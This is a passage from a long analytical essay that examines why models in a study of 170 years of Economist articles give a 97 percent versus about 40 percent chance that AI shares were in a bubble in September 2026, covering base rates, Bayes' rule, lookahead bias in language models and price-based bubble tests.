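The word "dynamic" suggests what that might be. An invented regime model shows how much memory can matter. In any month there is a 0.2 percent chance that a bubble starts and, if one is under way, a 2.2 percent chance that it ends. Bubbles then last just under four years on average and fill about 8 percent of months, the same starting point as in the logistic example. From some date onwards, the magazine prints articles each month that are twice as likely to appear during a bubble as at an ordinary time. The bubble probability rises like this:

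| Months of such articles | Bubble probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 11 | 97% |

The probability rises even though the articles are no more alarming in the eleventh month than in the first, because the model adds each month's evidence to the evidence from earlier months. A model that used only the latest month's evidence would stay at 15 percent throughout, and one that used the last three months' evidence would settle at about 40 percent.

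Adding up evidence in this way is correct if each month brings new evidence. But journalists tend to write about the same boom for months, often quoting the same people, so the April articles may mostly repeat the March ones. If each month contained only a quarter as much new evidence, its articles would be 1.19 times as likely in a bubble instead of twice as likely (1.19 to the fourth power is about 2), and the bubble probability after eleven months would be 34 percent. Changing the assumption about how much journalists repeat themselves therefore lowers the answer by 63 points, which is more than the whole gap in the study.

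A dynamic factor model differs from this regime model but also carries information forward from month to month. Nothing in the coverage rules out a long memory in the alternatives too, but if they carry less forward, persistence could explain much of the difference. AI had been the dominant story in financial markets for well over a year by September 2026, so a model with a long memory would have had plenty of information to accumulate.

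The treatment of noise could work in the same direction. Random error in a signal flattens a regression's slope, an effect called attenuation. Some high readings then come from ordinary months with large errors, so a high reading is a less reliable sign of a bubble. A dynamic factor model filters out some of the noise and should get a steeper slope from the same history. In that case, its 97 percent would partly reflect a better signal, and the alternatives would be too cautious. But if the language model's errors are shared across features, the factor model would underestimate the noise and its 97 percent would be overconfident, even though the headline readings would look the same.

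Scaling is a less likely cause, at least if the researchers fitted their curves to dated bubbles. If every value of z doubled, the regression would halve b, and bz would not change. Scaling could matter if they fixed the curve in advance, or if the models compared September with different periods, such as the whole archive in one model and the last few decades in another.

Finally, the percentages may not all measure the same thing. If September 2026 was in the loudest 3 percent of months since 1843, and 40 percent of such months have been bubble months, a model that produced percentiles would give 97 and a calibrated model would give 40. Both would be correct. The dot-com reading makes it unlikely that the 97 is a percentile, as the count of louder months showed, but both figures could also be correct if the 97 is a regime probability. September could be 97 percent likely to belong to the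 loud state even if fewer than half of the months in that state were bubbles.

Of these explanations, a longer memory combined with a steeper curve seems the most likely, because it fits both the model's name and the agreement between the alternatives. Anyone with the researchers' monthly scores could test it. Putting all three signals through the same curve would show how much of the gap comes from the final formula. In the dynamic factor model, setting Φ to zero would remove each month's dependence on the month before and show how much of the gap comes from persistence, and using equal weights would show how much comes from the weights. If setting Φ to zero were enough to lower the 97 percent to around 40, the dispute would be about how much new evidence another month of similar articles provides.

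## Why about 40 percent is still far above the historical average

A 40 percent chance of a bubble means there is probably no bubble, but that reading would still be alarming from a model that usually gives 5 percent. If the model usually gave 35 percent, it would be unremarkable. To judge the reading, we would want each model's long-run average, the spread of its readings and the percentile of its reading for September 2026. News reports on the study don't give any of these for any of the three models. Techkoll repeats EFN's description of the lower readings as far above the historical average, but doesn't give that average.

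### What the average should be

If a model is calibrated, its average reading equals the base rate, which here is the share of months with a bubble under way. The 22 bubble episodes therefore give a rough idea of what the average should be. News reports don't list their dates, so assume that each lasted three years and that all of them fell within the archive's 170 years. That makes 66 years of bubbles, and the base rate depends on what the models are estimating:

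- If it is the chance of a bubble in one particular country, the ten countries have 1,700 years of history between them, and the base rate is 66 / 1,700, or about 4 percent.
- If it is the chance of a bubble in at least one of the ten, the base rate could be as high as 66 / 170, or 39 percent. Overlaps would lower it, and there were probably many, because booms often spread across borders. If bubbles always came in pairs, it would be 19 percent.

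A 40 percent reading is ten times the average if the base rate is 4 percent, but it is ordinary if the base rate is 39 percent, in which case September's articles are no evidence of a bubble. EFN's description makes the higher base rate unlikely, though that description reached Techkoll's readers third-hand.

American history also suggests a low base rate, at least for a single country. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) describes bubbles as "extremely rare", partly because it counts only booms that ended in a crash. A looser definition would give a higher base rate and make 40 percent less remarkable.

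Even without the spread, the average limits how common high readings can be. If a model's monthly readings average 10 percent, at most a quarter of them can be 40 percent or higher, because a quarter at 40 percent would produce that average even if all the others were zero. A reading of 40 percent would therefore be in the top quarter, and by the same reasoning a reading of 97 percent would be in the top tenth or so. The real shares would be smaller, since the other readings wouldn't all be zero.

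### Crying wolf

The study calls the press's habit of overstating danger "crying wolf", according to Wilkins. The articles imply a crash probability of about 20 percent on average, compared with the actual 5.7 percent reported by 中财网 and Sputnik. Over 170 years, or 340 half-years, a 5.7 percent rate works out to about 19 crashes, or one every nine years. A 20 percent rate would have meant about 68, or one every two and a half years.

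Even the least pessimistic monthly estimate, 12 percent in the passage that Roush quotes, is more than twice the actual frequency.

Journalists have reasons to exaggerate, because readers remember a crash that nobody warned them about and forget most false alarms. But some of the exaggeration could come from the language model, which has to produce a percentage even for an article whose author never thought of one. The model may seldom produce 1 or 2 percent when the subject is financial risk, in which case the floor of 12 percent would partly reflect how it generates numbers.

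Steady exaggeration matters little to the bubble index, whoever is exaggerating. An implied crash probability of 20 percent is normal, so 30 percent is a sign that something has changed, even if the true risk is far below 30 percent. The researchers therefore look for reporting that is intense by its own past standards. The method works less well if the exaggeration has grown over time, because the index then counts part of that growth as evidence of a bubble.

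### Why 5.7 percent is the wrong yardstick

The 40 percent is about bubbles and the 5.7 percent is about crashes. A bubble that lasts for years bursts only once, so the ratio between the two figures doesn't mean that the danger is seven times its normal level.

Suppose that every crash ended a bubble that had lasted two years. Only the last six of each bubble's 24 months would be followed by a crash within six months, so there would be four times as many bubble months as months followed by a crash that soon. The base rate for bubbles would be 4 × 5.7 percent, or about 23 percent. If the bubbles had lasted four years, it would be about 46 percent, and a reading of 40 percent would be slightly below average. But if wars and bank failures caused most of the crashes, the base rate for bubbles could be lower than 5.7 percent. We therefore can't use the frequency of crashes to judge whether 40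 percent is high.

The 5.7 percent figure should be compared with an estimate of the chance of a crash in the six months after September 2026. News reports don't include one, and a boom is a poor basis for guessing it. Goetzmann and colleagues found that volatility rises after booms, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely.

### How much the articles add to the base rate

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence behind each reading would have to be. It works with odds:

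odds after the evidence = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often such evidence appears in bubble months, divided by how often it appears in ordinary months. Take a base rate of 10 percent, an illustrative figure between the 4 and 19 percent above. The odds of a bubble are then 1 to 9 before anyone reads the articles. A reading of 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3, so the articles must have multiplied the odds by

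(2/3) / (1/9) = 6

A reading of 97 percent means odds of 97 to 3, so they must have multiplied the odds by

(97/3) / (1/9) = 291

Every month had a bubble warning, so the mere presence of one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves a 10 percent chance unchanged.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 months are bubble months and 900 are ordinary. The press is as loud as it was in September 2026 in 60 of the bubble months (60 percent) and 90 of the ordinary ones (10 percent), a ratio of 6. Then 60 of the 150 loud months, or 40 percent, are bubble months. Most loud months are false alarms, but a loud month is still four times as likely as the average month to be part of a bubble.

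With the same 60 bubble months, the odds would reach 97 percent only if no more than about two of the 900 ordinary months were that loud, or about four false alarms over the whole 170 years. That is hard to believe, because the press has exaggerated the risk of a crash for as long as the archive goes back. The dynamic factor model could still be right if it relies on long runs of loud months, which should be rarer outside bubbles than single loud months. But such runs would have to almost never happen in ordinary times.

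The base rate matters a great deal for the 40 percent reading:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 40% | Likelihood ratio needed for 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16 | 776 |
| 10% | 6 | 291 |
| 19% | 2.8 | 138 |
| 39% | 1.04 | 51 |

If the base rate is well below 40 percent, September's articles made a bubble more likely under all three models. The factor by which they raised the odds is about 48 times as large under the dynamic factor model as under the two alternatives, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 39 percent, the articles would be almost no evidence of a bubble under the alternative models but still strong evidence under the dynamic factor model.

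### Three readings of the same articles

Agreement among three models would be strong evidence of a bubble if the models were independent. Raising the probability from a base rate of 10 percent to 40 percent multiplies the odds by 6. Three independent readings of 40 percent would therefore multiply the odds by 216, bringing them to 24 to 1. That is a probability of 96 percent, almost as high as the figure in the headlines.

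Multiplying the study's three readings together in this way would count every article three times, because the models share the same scores.

A standard formula gives the number of independent readings that would be as informative as n overlapping ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the readings' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that every reading is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. The three invented sets of weights in the previous section look very different, but the errors they produce have an average correlation of about 0.7. With that value, three readings are worth

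3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25

independent ones. Even that is probably generous, because errors that the features share would raise ρ. At 0.9, the three readings are worth 1.07.

The agreement among the three models still makes it less likely that September looks unusual only because of one choice of weights. If one model had put September below its own average, there would be much less reason to take the other two seriously. But researchers would need other articles, or data that don't come from journalists, to check the scores themselves.

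### Few warnings about individual stocks

In a study of other articles, Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School examined 5,306 boom-bust episodes over 43 years and found that few articles about soaring individual stocks used words such as "bubble". Their work challenges the common belief that bubbles become obvious before they burst. It also seems at first to contradict the idea that the press always gives false warnings of bubbles. Grotteria and his colleagues, by contrast, found bubble warnings in every month for 170 years.

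Both findings can be true, because one counts articles and the other counts months. The Economist's archive contains about 230 financial articles a month. If only one in 20 contained a bubble warning, and each article were independent of the others, the chance of a month without any warning would be

0.95^230 ≈ 0.0000075

or about 1 in 130,000. There are only 2,040 months in 170 years, so there would very likely be a warning in every one of them, even though 95 percent of the articles had none.

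The articles also differ in kind. A report on one company's rising share price will usually explain the rise, perhaps with a new product or higher profits, while an editorial on the whole market is more likely to discuss whether prices make sense. A language model can also give a high speculation score to an article that never uses the word "bubble".

The findings are harder to reconcile on how useful the press is as a warning system. If journalists rarely express doubts about the particular shares about to collapse, a market-wide index must get most of its signal from general commentary. That commentary could still become gloomier during bubbles, so Greenwood and Stolborg's result doesn't refute the index. But the result fits better with articles multiplying the odds of a bubble by 6 than by 291. It is also a reason to be careful about applying either figure to a single company such as Nvidia,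 because general worries about the market are weak evidence about any one share.

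## How well the index separated past bubbles from ordinary times

Grotteria and his colleagues tested their index on the 22 past bubbles in ten countries. Techkoll reports an overall result of 74 percent, and 94 percent for the dot-com bubble alone. Reporters don't break the results down by model, so these figures can't show directly whether the model behind the 97 percent figure has a better record than the two behind the figure of about 40 percent.

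### What the 74 percent measures

Press reports explain the 74 percent figure in two ways. Techkoll reports that the index was higher in a bubble month than in an ordinary month in 74 percent of comparisons, while 中财网 reports that the index caught the signal in 74 percent of bubble periods. The second version doesn't fit a count of 22 bubbles, because 16 out of 22 is 73 percent and 17 out of 22 is 77 percent. It also makes little sense of the separate percentage for the dot-com bubble, since the index either caught that bubble or missed it. Techkoll's version fits both the 74 percent figure and the dot-com figure.

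In an invented example, three bubble months have index values of 9, 6 and 4, and four ordinary months have values of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Pairing each bubble month with each ordinary month gives 12 pairs. The 9 is higher than all four ordinary values, the 6 is higher than three and the 4 is higher than two, so the bubble month has the higher value in 9 of the 12 pairs, or 75 percent. Random values would give about 50 percent, and perfect separation would give 100 percent.

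A score of 74 percent allows many false alarms. If the index follows a bell curve with the same spread in bubble months and ordinary months, its average would be about 0.9 standard deviations higher in bubble months. An alarm set to catch half of the bubble months would also go off in 18 percent of ordinary months. If one month in ten is a bubble month, that alarm would be correct 50 times and false 163 times in 1,000 months.

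The test may understate how well the index identifies bubbles. If the researchers compared a single worldwide index with each country's bubbles, then early 2000 counts as an ordinary time for any country whose own shares were calm, and the magazine's heavy coverage of Wall Street counts as a false alarm. A separate index for each country would probably do better.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

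The passage that Wilkins quotes from the paper names three successes: the dot-com bubble, the Savings and Loan crisis and the housing boom before the financial crisis. It credits the index with identifying "many" episodes, so there were presumably misses, but reporters don't name any. The averages suggest that some results could have been poor. If every bubble counts equally and half of them did as well as the dot-com bubble, the other half would average

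(22 × 74 − 11 × 94) / 11 = 54 percent

which is barely better than guessing.

The AI boom resembles the dot-com boom more than most of the others, since both involve American technology shares that the financial press covers constantly, so the 94 percent figure may be more relevant. But choosing the most favorable comparison after seeing the results can easily lead to a wrong conclusion.

False alarms are harder to count. The archive contains bubble warnings in every month, so a false alarm has to mean a month when the index was unusually high and no bubble was under way. The count therefore depends on which periods are listed as bubbles. In October 1987 the American stock market fell by more than a fifth in one day, and newspapers surely covered it heavily. That coverage counts as a false alarm rather than a hit unless the list includes a bubble that ended in 1987.

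News reports don't identify who dated the 22 episodes. 中财网 calls them "known" bubbles, which suggests that the researchers took them from existing histories rather than choosing dates to suit the index. But historians date bubbles after the crash and tend to forget booms that ended gently. The test therefore measures how well the index identifies booms that people later called bubbles, and nobody yet knows whether the AI boom will be one of them.

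The end dates matter too. Suppose that a typical episode on the list lasts 36 months, and that prices are already falling in the last 12. Months before the peak beat ordinary months in 65 percent of comparisons, and months during the fall, when the newspapers are full of alarm, beat them in 92 percent. The overall score is

(24 × 65 + 12 × 92) / 36 = 74 percent

but anyone hoping for a warning before the peak would be relying on the 65. The researchers could settle this by publishing the score for the months before each peak.

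### Two numbers for the dot-com bubble

The 92 percent in Sputnik is the dynamic factor model's bubble probability for 2000. The 94 percent that Wilkins calls a probability is more likely a ranking score. 中财网 supports this reading because, after giving the 74 percent figure, it says the index was even more accurate during the internet bubble.

The model's 97 percent for September 2026 should therefore be compared with its 92 percent at the dot-com peak. Those probabilities equal odds of about 32 to 1 and 11.5 to 1, so the odds in September were nearly three times as high.

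Neither number shows how early the warning came. Вильтовский dates the signal to March 2000 and the bursting of the bubble to 2002, but the Nasdaq started falling in March 2000 and reached its lowest point in 2002. The signal therefore came at the peak, not two years before the fall. If the reading was already high in early 1997, anyone who sold then missed the Nasdaq nearly quadrupling, although the whole gain had disappeared by October 2002.

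### The 40 to 50 percent threshold

Sputnik claims that crashes followed whenever the index passed 40 to 50 percent. If this applied to the two alternative models, their September readings would be at the edge of a range that has always been followed by a crash, and "about 40 percent" would understate the danger. If it applies only to the dynamic factor model, it can't be used to interpret the other two models' readings, because 40 percent need not mean the same thing in each model.

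The threshold may instead apply to the articles' implied crash probability, in which case it doesn't apply to any of the three September readings. The most extreme months would naturally fall at 40 to 50 percent on that scale, although Sputnik uses the term "bubble index".

Whichever scale it belongs to, a perfect record can mean very little if there is no time limit. Crashes came in 5.7 percent of half-years, so the chance that at least one follows a randomly chosen month is 1 − 0.943^n, where n is the number of half-years allowed. Suppose that the index crossed the threshold on five separate occasions:

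| Time allowed for a crash | Chance after a random month | Chance of five out of five by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.7% | under 0.001% |
| 2 years | 21% | 0.04% |
| 5 years | 44% | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 69% | 16% |

Five crashes within two years of each crossing would be impressive. Five within ten years could be luck.

It also matters whether the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the historical readings. If the highest reading not followed by a crash was 39 percent, any threshold of 40 percent or more would have a perfect record on that history, but the index could still cross it next time without a crash following. Without a list of the times the index crossed the threshold, that record isn't a good reason to raise the 40 percent estimate or to trust the 97 percent one.

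### Forecasting the Nasdaq

中财网 reports another test, in which the index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11 percent. It doesn't give the benchmark or the years, or say whether the forecasts were for data the researchers had held back. The usual benchmark in such tests is the average past return.

An 11 percent improvement is useful but small. If forecasts based on the average miss by 25 percentage points in a typical year, forecasts using the index would miss by about 22. If the 11 percent refers to squared errors, as it often does in this kind of research, they would miss by nearly 24.

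Whether the data were held back is crucial, because adding predictors to a regression always reduces the error on the data used to fit it, even if the predictors are worthless. On average, k worthless predictors fitted to n independent observations reduce the squared error by k / (n − 1). The Nasdaq began in 1971, so a sample ending in 2013 has about 42 separate years. Five worthless predictors would then give

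5 / 41 = 12 percent

which is slightly better than the reported result. Using monthly data doesn't help much, since the 12-month returns from January and from February have 11 months in common. On held-back data, worthless predictors usually make forecasts worse, so an 11 percent improvement there would be a real achievement.

Even then, the improvement might come from a single episode. In an invented 40-year example, the benchmark misses by 20 points in 38 years and by 50 points in two dot-com crash years. Reducing the two large misses to 37 points would lower the total squared error by 11 percent, even with no improvement in the other 38 years.

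The test also can't show whether 97 or 40 percent is the better estimate. A regression of returns on the index estimates its own slope, so two models that convert the same signal into different probabilities could produce much the same return forecasts.

### Fitting the past

The historical test may also be overfitted. If the researchers chose the weights that best separated the 22 bubbles from ordinary months and then tested them on the same bubbles, 74 percent is too high. A fairer test would leave out one bubble, fit the weights on the other 21, score the omitted one and repeat this for all 22. It would have to leave out whole episodes rather than single months, because July 1999 would be easy to predict with weights fitted on June 1999.

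This problem should affect the dynamic factor model's signal less than a regression's, because a standard factor model finds its weights without using bubble dates. Choosing the features from theory before looking at results also helps. *Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023) similarly used theories of bubbles to decide how to summarise market narratives for an earlier prediction model.

### A language model with hindsight

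The language model introduces lookahead bias, which no choice of weights can fix. Its training data almost certainly include many accounts of the crashes of 1929 and 2000. Given an article from September 1929, the model may produce a high crash probability because its training data covered the October crash, whatever the article's wording.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) traces lookahead bias to training data that contain both the original news and later reports of how the market reacted, so a model learns the two together. The paper tests for this by asking for a forecast about a company at a particular date without supplying a headline, accounts or any other context. If the model still predicts a direction, the answer must come from its training data. Researchers could test the bubble index the same way by giving the model only a date, such as August 1929, and asking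 for a crash probability. If the answers ranked bubble months well above ordinary ones, the articles would account for much less of the 74 percent.

Recent experiments suggest that the bias can be large. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, reduced the influence of memorised outcomes on five language models trading the shares of five very large companies. The most affected model's average returns fell by 67.1 percent in the period its training data covered. In 2025, which was outside that period, the adjustment made little difference to the three larger models. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation, FINSABER, in which much of the language models' excess return disappeared after controls for lookahead bias and survivorship bias, which comes from testing only on companies that lasted.

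However, hindsight doesn't explain everything. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models, each trained only on text up to a certain year between 2013 and 2024. Models whose training data ended before the outcomes still predicted share returns from news headlines, with a very high Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20. Models whose training data covered the outcomes gained a further 0.26 percentage points per standard deviation.

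These experiments are about trading, so their numbers don't apply to the bubble study. Rating how speculative an article sounds doesn't require a forecast, so a model's knowledge of later events should distort that score less than the implied crash probability, which is close to a forecast. The *DatedGPT* models wouldn't solve the problem for the Economist archive either. The earliest has a cut-off of 2013, so even its training data could describe how every bubble in the archive ended.

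Hindsight about past bubbles would distort the curve that converts the signal into a probability, so it would affect the reading for September 2026 even though that month had no outcome to memorise. Suppose that the articles alone would rank a bubble month above an ordinary one 64 percent of the time, and that hindsight raises this to 74 percent. Suppose also that the signal follows bell curves of equal spread in bubble and ordinary months, and that the base rate of bubbles is 10 percent. A month with a signal three standard deviations above the ordinary average would then get a bubble probability of 53 percent instead of the correct 31 percent.

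In the statements reporters quote, the researchers address false alarms but not overfitting or hindsight. The study covers ten countries and 170 years, which at least partly answers the complaint that bubbles are rare.

### Which model the record favours

The 74 percent gives some idea of how extreme September's articles would have to be to justify each reading. At a base rate of 10 percent, they must multiply the odds of a bubble by 6 to reach 40 percent and by 291 to reach 97. If the index follows bell curves that produce a ranking score of 74 percent, the levels needed, in standard deviations above the ordinary average, are:

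| Spread of bubble months | Level needed for 40% | Level needed for 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ordinary months | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Twice as wide | 2.3 | 3.8 |

A level of 2.4 is unusual but believable, since about one ordinary month in 130 would reach it. Fewer than one in 10,000 would reach 3.8, and there have been only about 2,200 months since 1843. Sputnik reports that several indicators are near or above their dot-com peaks, so September may have been very extreme. The 74 percent may also understate how well the dynamic factor model separates bubbles from ordinary times, if it comes from a simpler version of the index. But if it is that model's own score, the model's long memory can't justify the 97 percent, because the score already includes the memory's effect.

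The published record favours the readings of about 40 percent, though not by enough to rule out 97 percent. It supports the claim that the index does better than guessing, but 22 bubbles are too few to support near-certainty. Even if the dynamic factor model had given 97 percent in 22 separate episodes and all 22 had been bubbles, a model whose 97 percent readings were right only 87 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of a record that good.

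Better evidence would come from forecasts that nobody can revise. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), researchers forecast when bubbles would end and at first published only a checksum of each document, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. When the researchers later released the documents, readers could verify that the forecasts hadn't been changed. In one case, the bubble had already ended when the researchers made their forecast.

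The September readings are also on record before anyone knows the outcome. If AI shares turn out to have been in a bubble, that result will favour the dynamic factor model over the alternatives by 97/40, or about 2.4 to 1. If not, it will favour the alternatives by 60/3, or 20 to 1.

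## How modelling choices move bubble estimates based on prices and judgement

Models that use share prices instead of newspaper articles can also give very different answers when researchers change one setting. Experts who weigh the evidence without a model can reach very different answers too.

### Crashes after a steep rise

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance, because shares that have risen steeply do not go on to earn unusually low returns on average. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested his claim on American industries between 1926 and 2014. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a rise of at least 50 percent over five years.

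They found 40 of these run-ups, 21 of which ended in a crash. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 percent in the industry's shares from any point in the two years after the run-up.

Fama was right about average returns, which roughly matched the market's over the next two years. But the chance of a crash was 53 percent, compared with 14 percent for an industry in any two-year period. The same data therefore look reassuring if researchers measure average returns and alarming if they measure crashes.

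The chance of a crash also depends on how large a rise they require:

| Rise required over two years | US run-ups | US crash rate | International run-ups | International crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The US odds of a crash are 16 times as high in the last row as in the first. In the bubble study, the odds of a bubble differ between models by a factor of about 48.

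A larger rise is stronger evidence, so some of this difference is real. But an American industry that has risen by 160 percent meets all five requirements, so somebody has to choose which row to quote. The last row describes it best but contains only 15 cases, 12 of which crashed. Even if those cases were independent, the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent. Industries tend to boom together, though, and the 21 crashes in the 100 percent row fall into only about eight periods.

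The definition of a crash is also open to dispute. Richardson (2018), in slides for an event at the Wharton School, calculated that even without a bubble, a typical industry's expected maximum fall over two years would be around 40 percent from ordinary ups and downs, or 33 percent with a normal upward trend. However, real industries fell by 40 percent less often than this implies, as the 14 percent base rate shows. Greenwood and colleagues also found that accounting for past volatility only modestly weakened the link between run-ups and crashes.

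Their list of the 40 run-ups gives each industry's largest fall, so readers can recount the crashes using other cutoffs. With a cutoff of 30 percent, 22 of the 40 crashed, and with 50 percent, 18 did. A 20 percent cutoff changes the count much more, to 31. Any cutoff between 33 and 44 percent gives the same count, because no industry's largest fall was in that range. The choice of a 40 percent cutoff therefore matters less than the size of the run-up.

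These rates are for whole industries. Nvidia's shares were about 48 percent below their peak in late November 2026, according to 中财网, but single companies fall that far much more often than industries do.

### Tests for explosive prices

Another method looks for a particular kind of price growth. It starts from the equation

y_t = ρy_(t−1) + e_t

where y_t is the price in month t and e_t is a random shock. If ρ is below 1, the price tends to return to its usual level after a shock. If ρ is exactly 1, which statisticians call a unit root, the price has no usual level to return to. If ρ is above 1, the price rises faster the higher it gets, and economists call the growth explosive. The traditional test looks for values below 1. Bubble researchers look for values above 1, at the right-hand end of the range, so they call theirs a right-tailed unit-root test.

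A single test on a long history can miss a bubble, because the boom and the crash partly cancel out. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many stretches of the data, called windows, with different start and end dates, and keep the strongest result. They have to set a minimum length for these windows. With T observations, a common rule sets it at this share of the data:

0.01 + 1.8 / √T

For ten years of monthly prices, T is 120 and the minimum window is 21 months. For daily prices over the same period, T is about 2,520 and the minimum window is 116 trading days, or about five and a half months. An eight-month boom could fill an entire window in the daily data. In the monthly data, every window that included it would also include at least 13 ordinary months, which could hide the boom.

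Setting a shorter minimum window can reveal a brief boom but make a long, mild one harder to detect. Shorter windows contain fewer observations, and allowing them means researchers test more windows. Chance therefore produces more extreme results, so researchers need stronger evidence to declare a bubble.

The choice of series can also change the result. A share price that grows by 1 percent a month has a ρ of 1.01 in dollars, so it counts as explosive even though its growth rate never rises. The logarithm of that price rises by the same amount each month, which is not explosive. If a company's share price and earnings both grow by 10 percent in one year, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, the price is explosive even in logarithms, but the price-earnings ratio stays the same.

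Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, studied the Nasdaq and the seven large technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven. They found bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all the companies except Apple, so a study of Apple alone would have found no bubble. A second technique, which estimates how far ρ is from 1, gave milder results. Growth was close to the borderline for all the series, and "mildly explosive" only for Nvidia and Tesla between 2017 and 2021.

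The test doesn't always distinguish booms from crashes either. *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1940 to 2023. The periods the test flagged included the dot-com bubble, but also the crashes of October 1987 and early 2020. The paper separated rises from falls by comparing the average ratio with a fixed value, which is another modelling choice.

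A positive test result also doesn't give the probability of a bubble, which depends partly on how common bubbles are. If 10 percent of months are in a bubble, and a test flags 60 percent of those months and 5 percent of ordinary ones, a flagged month has a 57 percent chance of being in a bubble, not 95 percent.

### The log-periodic power law

The log-periodic power law model goes further and estimates when a bubble will end. It fits this curve to the price p:

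ln p = A + τ^m × [B + C cos(ω ln τ + φ)]

Here τ is the time left until the critical time, when the bubble should end, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how the price accelerates. In a bubble, B is negative, so the price rises as the critical time approaches. The cosine adds waves of optimism and doubt that speed up towards the end. A sets the curve's level, C sets the size of the waves, and ω and φ set their timing.

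The curve has seven unknown numbers, including the critical time, and quite different combinations can fit the same prices. Take an invented share that rises by 49 percent in 20 months and by another 49 percent in the next 12. Without the waves, the curve can pass exactly through all three prices with any of these values of m:

| Value of m | Months left until the critical time |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 |
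| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 12 |

More data would narrow the range, but real prices are also noisy, and researchers have to choose when the boom began.

Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, added news to the model. They first measure how far the price is above or below the fitted curve, on a scale from −1 to 1. When it is above the curve, they calculate

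Bubble Score = price gap + α₁ × hype + α₂ × sentiment

Hype is the company's share of all news articles about a group of large companies, and sentiment runs from −1 for very negative articles to 1 for very positive ones. The modeller also chooses the weights α₁ and α₂.

If the price gap is 0.65, hype is 0.04 with a weight of 1, and sentiment is 0.1 with a weight of 0.5, the score is 0.74. The paper's cutoff is 0.8 for labelling a bubble and 0.7 for betting against a share, so this score is high enough to bet against the share but not to label it a bubble. Without the two news measures, the score would be 0.65, below both cutoffs.

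Positive news raises this score, while warnings in The Economist raise the bubble index. An article that warns of a bubble in a company's shares could therefore lower the score and raise the index. Both measures are defensible, because optimism can keep a bubble growing and warnings can show that people have noticed it.

The paper compares the price-only and news-based versions on two companies, the estate agency group Anywhere Real Estate and the fuel producer Aemetis. The two versions agreed on the major turning points, but the news-based one produced fewer brief signals. The paper attributes this partly to rules on minimum duration and cutoffs, so it is hard to tell how much the news contributed.

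Cao and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to forecast the score one to five days ahead and used the forecasts to trade property shares. For Anywhere Real Estate, the annualised return was 46 percent with three-day forecasts and 86 percent with five-day forecasts. These returns came from two and three trades, respectively, so they are weak evidence for either forecast length. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the score can wrongly flag growth backed by strong earnings as a bubble, and give Nvidia between 2018 and 2022 as an example.

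### Several methods applied to AI

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) compares these and other methods for judging the AI boom. It reviews existing evidence up to May 2026 but runs no tests of its own. It proposes a study using share prices, company accounts, news coverage, private funding rounds and spending on data centres, preferably with data going back to 2018 or earlier.

The methods can give conflicting results for the same company. A unit-root test could find explosive growth in a chipmaker's share price, while a valuation model could justify the price with the company's profits. A test that used only Nvidia's share price would leave out its revenue, which was $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. A valuation model, however, depends on guesses about profits many years away.

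Wang and Chen also propose checking whether investment in AI can pay for itself. In their simplified formula, yearly AI revenue has to cover

capital spending / useful life + running costs + r × invested capital

where r is the return that investors require. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for 2026. If r is 10 percent and the equipment lasts six years, that year's investment needs $204 billion of revenue a year before running costs. If it lasts three years, it needs about $332 billion. Nobody yet knows how long the newest AI chips will stay useful, so an analyst could make the same investment look sound or reckless by changing one number.

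Wang and Chen conclude that parts of the AI market are in bubbles, rather than giving a single probability. They see more danger in highly valued private AI developers, speculative data centres and software companies with thin profits than in the leading suppliers of chips and other infrastructure. An overall figure could hide these differences, because it depends on how much weight each part gets.

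### Owen Lamont's 70 percent

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, used judgement to put the chance of a bubble at 70 percent. Fortune reported his estimate on 18 November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). Like the study's figures, it is the chance that a bubble already exists, not that a crash is coming. Fortune's headline refers to an AI bubble, while 中财网 describes a bubble in US shares. The second description fits Lamont's method better, because he looks mainly at the whole stock market.

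His method is a checklist of four signs:

- Shares are overvalued.
- Many investors think prices are too high but will keep rising.
- Companies are selling large amounts of new shares.
- Investors are pouring money into the market.

In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont argued that the third sign was missing because there was no wave of stock-market listings and companies were buying back their own shares. In February 2026 he still counted only three of the four signs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, reported that by June Lamont was more worried but had not reached a verdict. By November Lamont saw all four signs.

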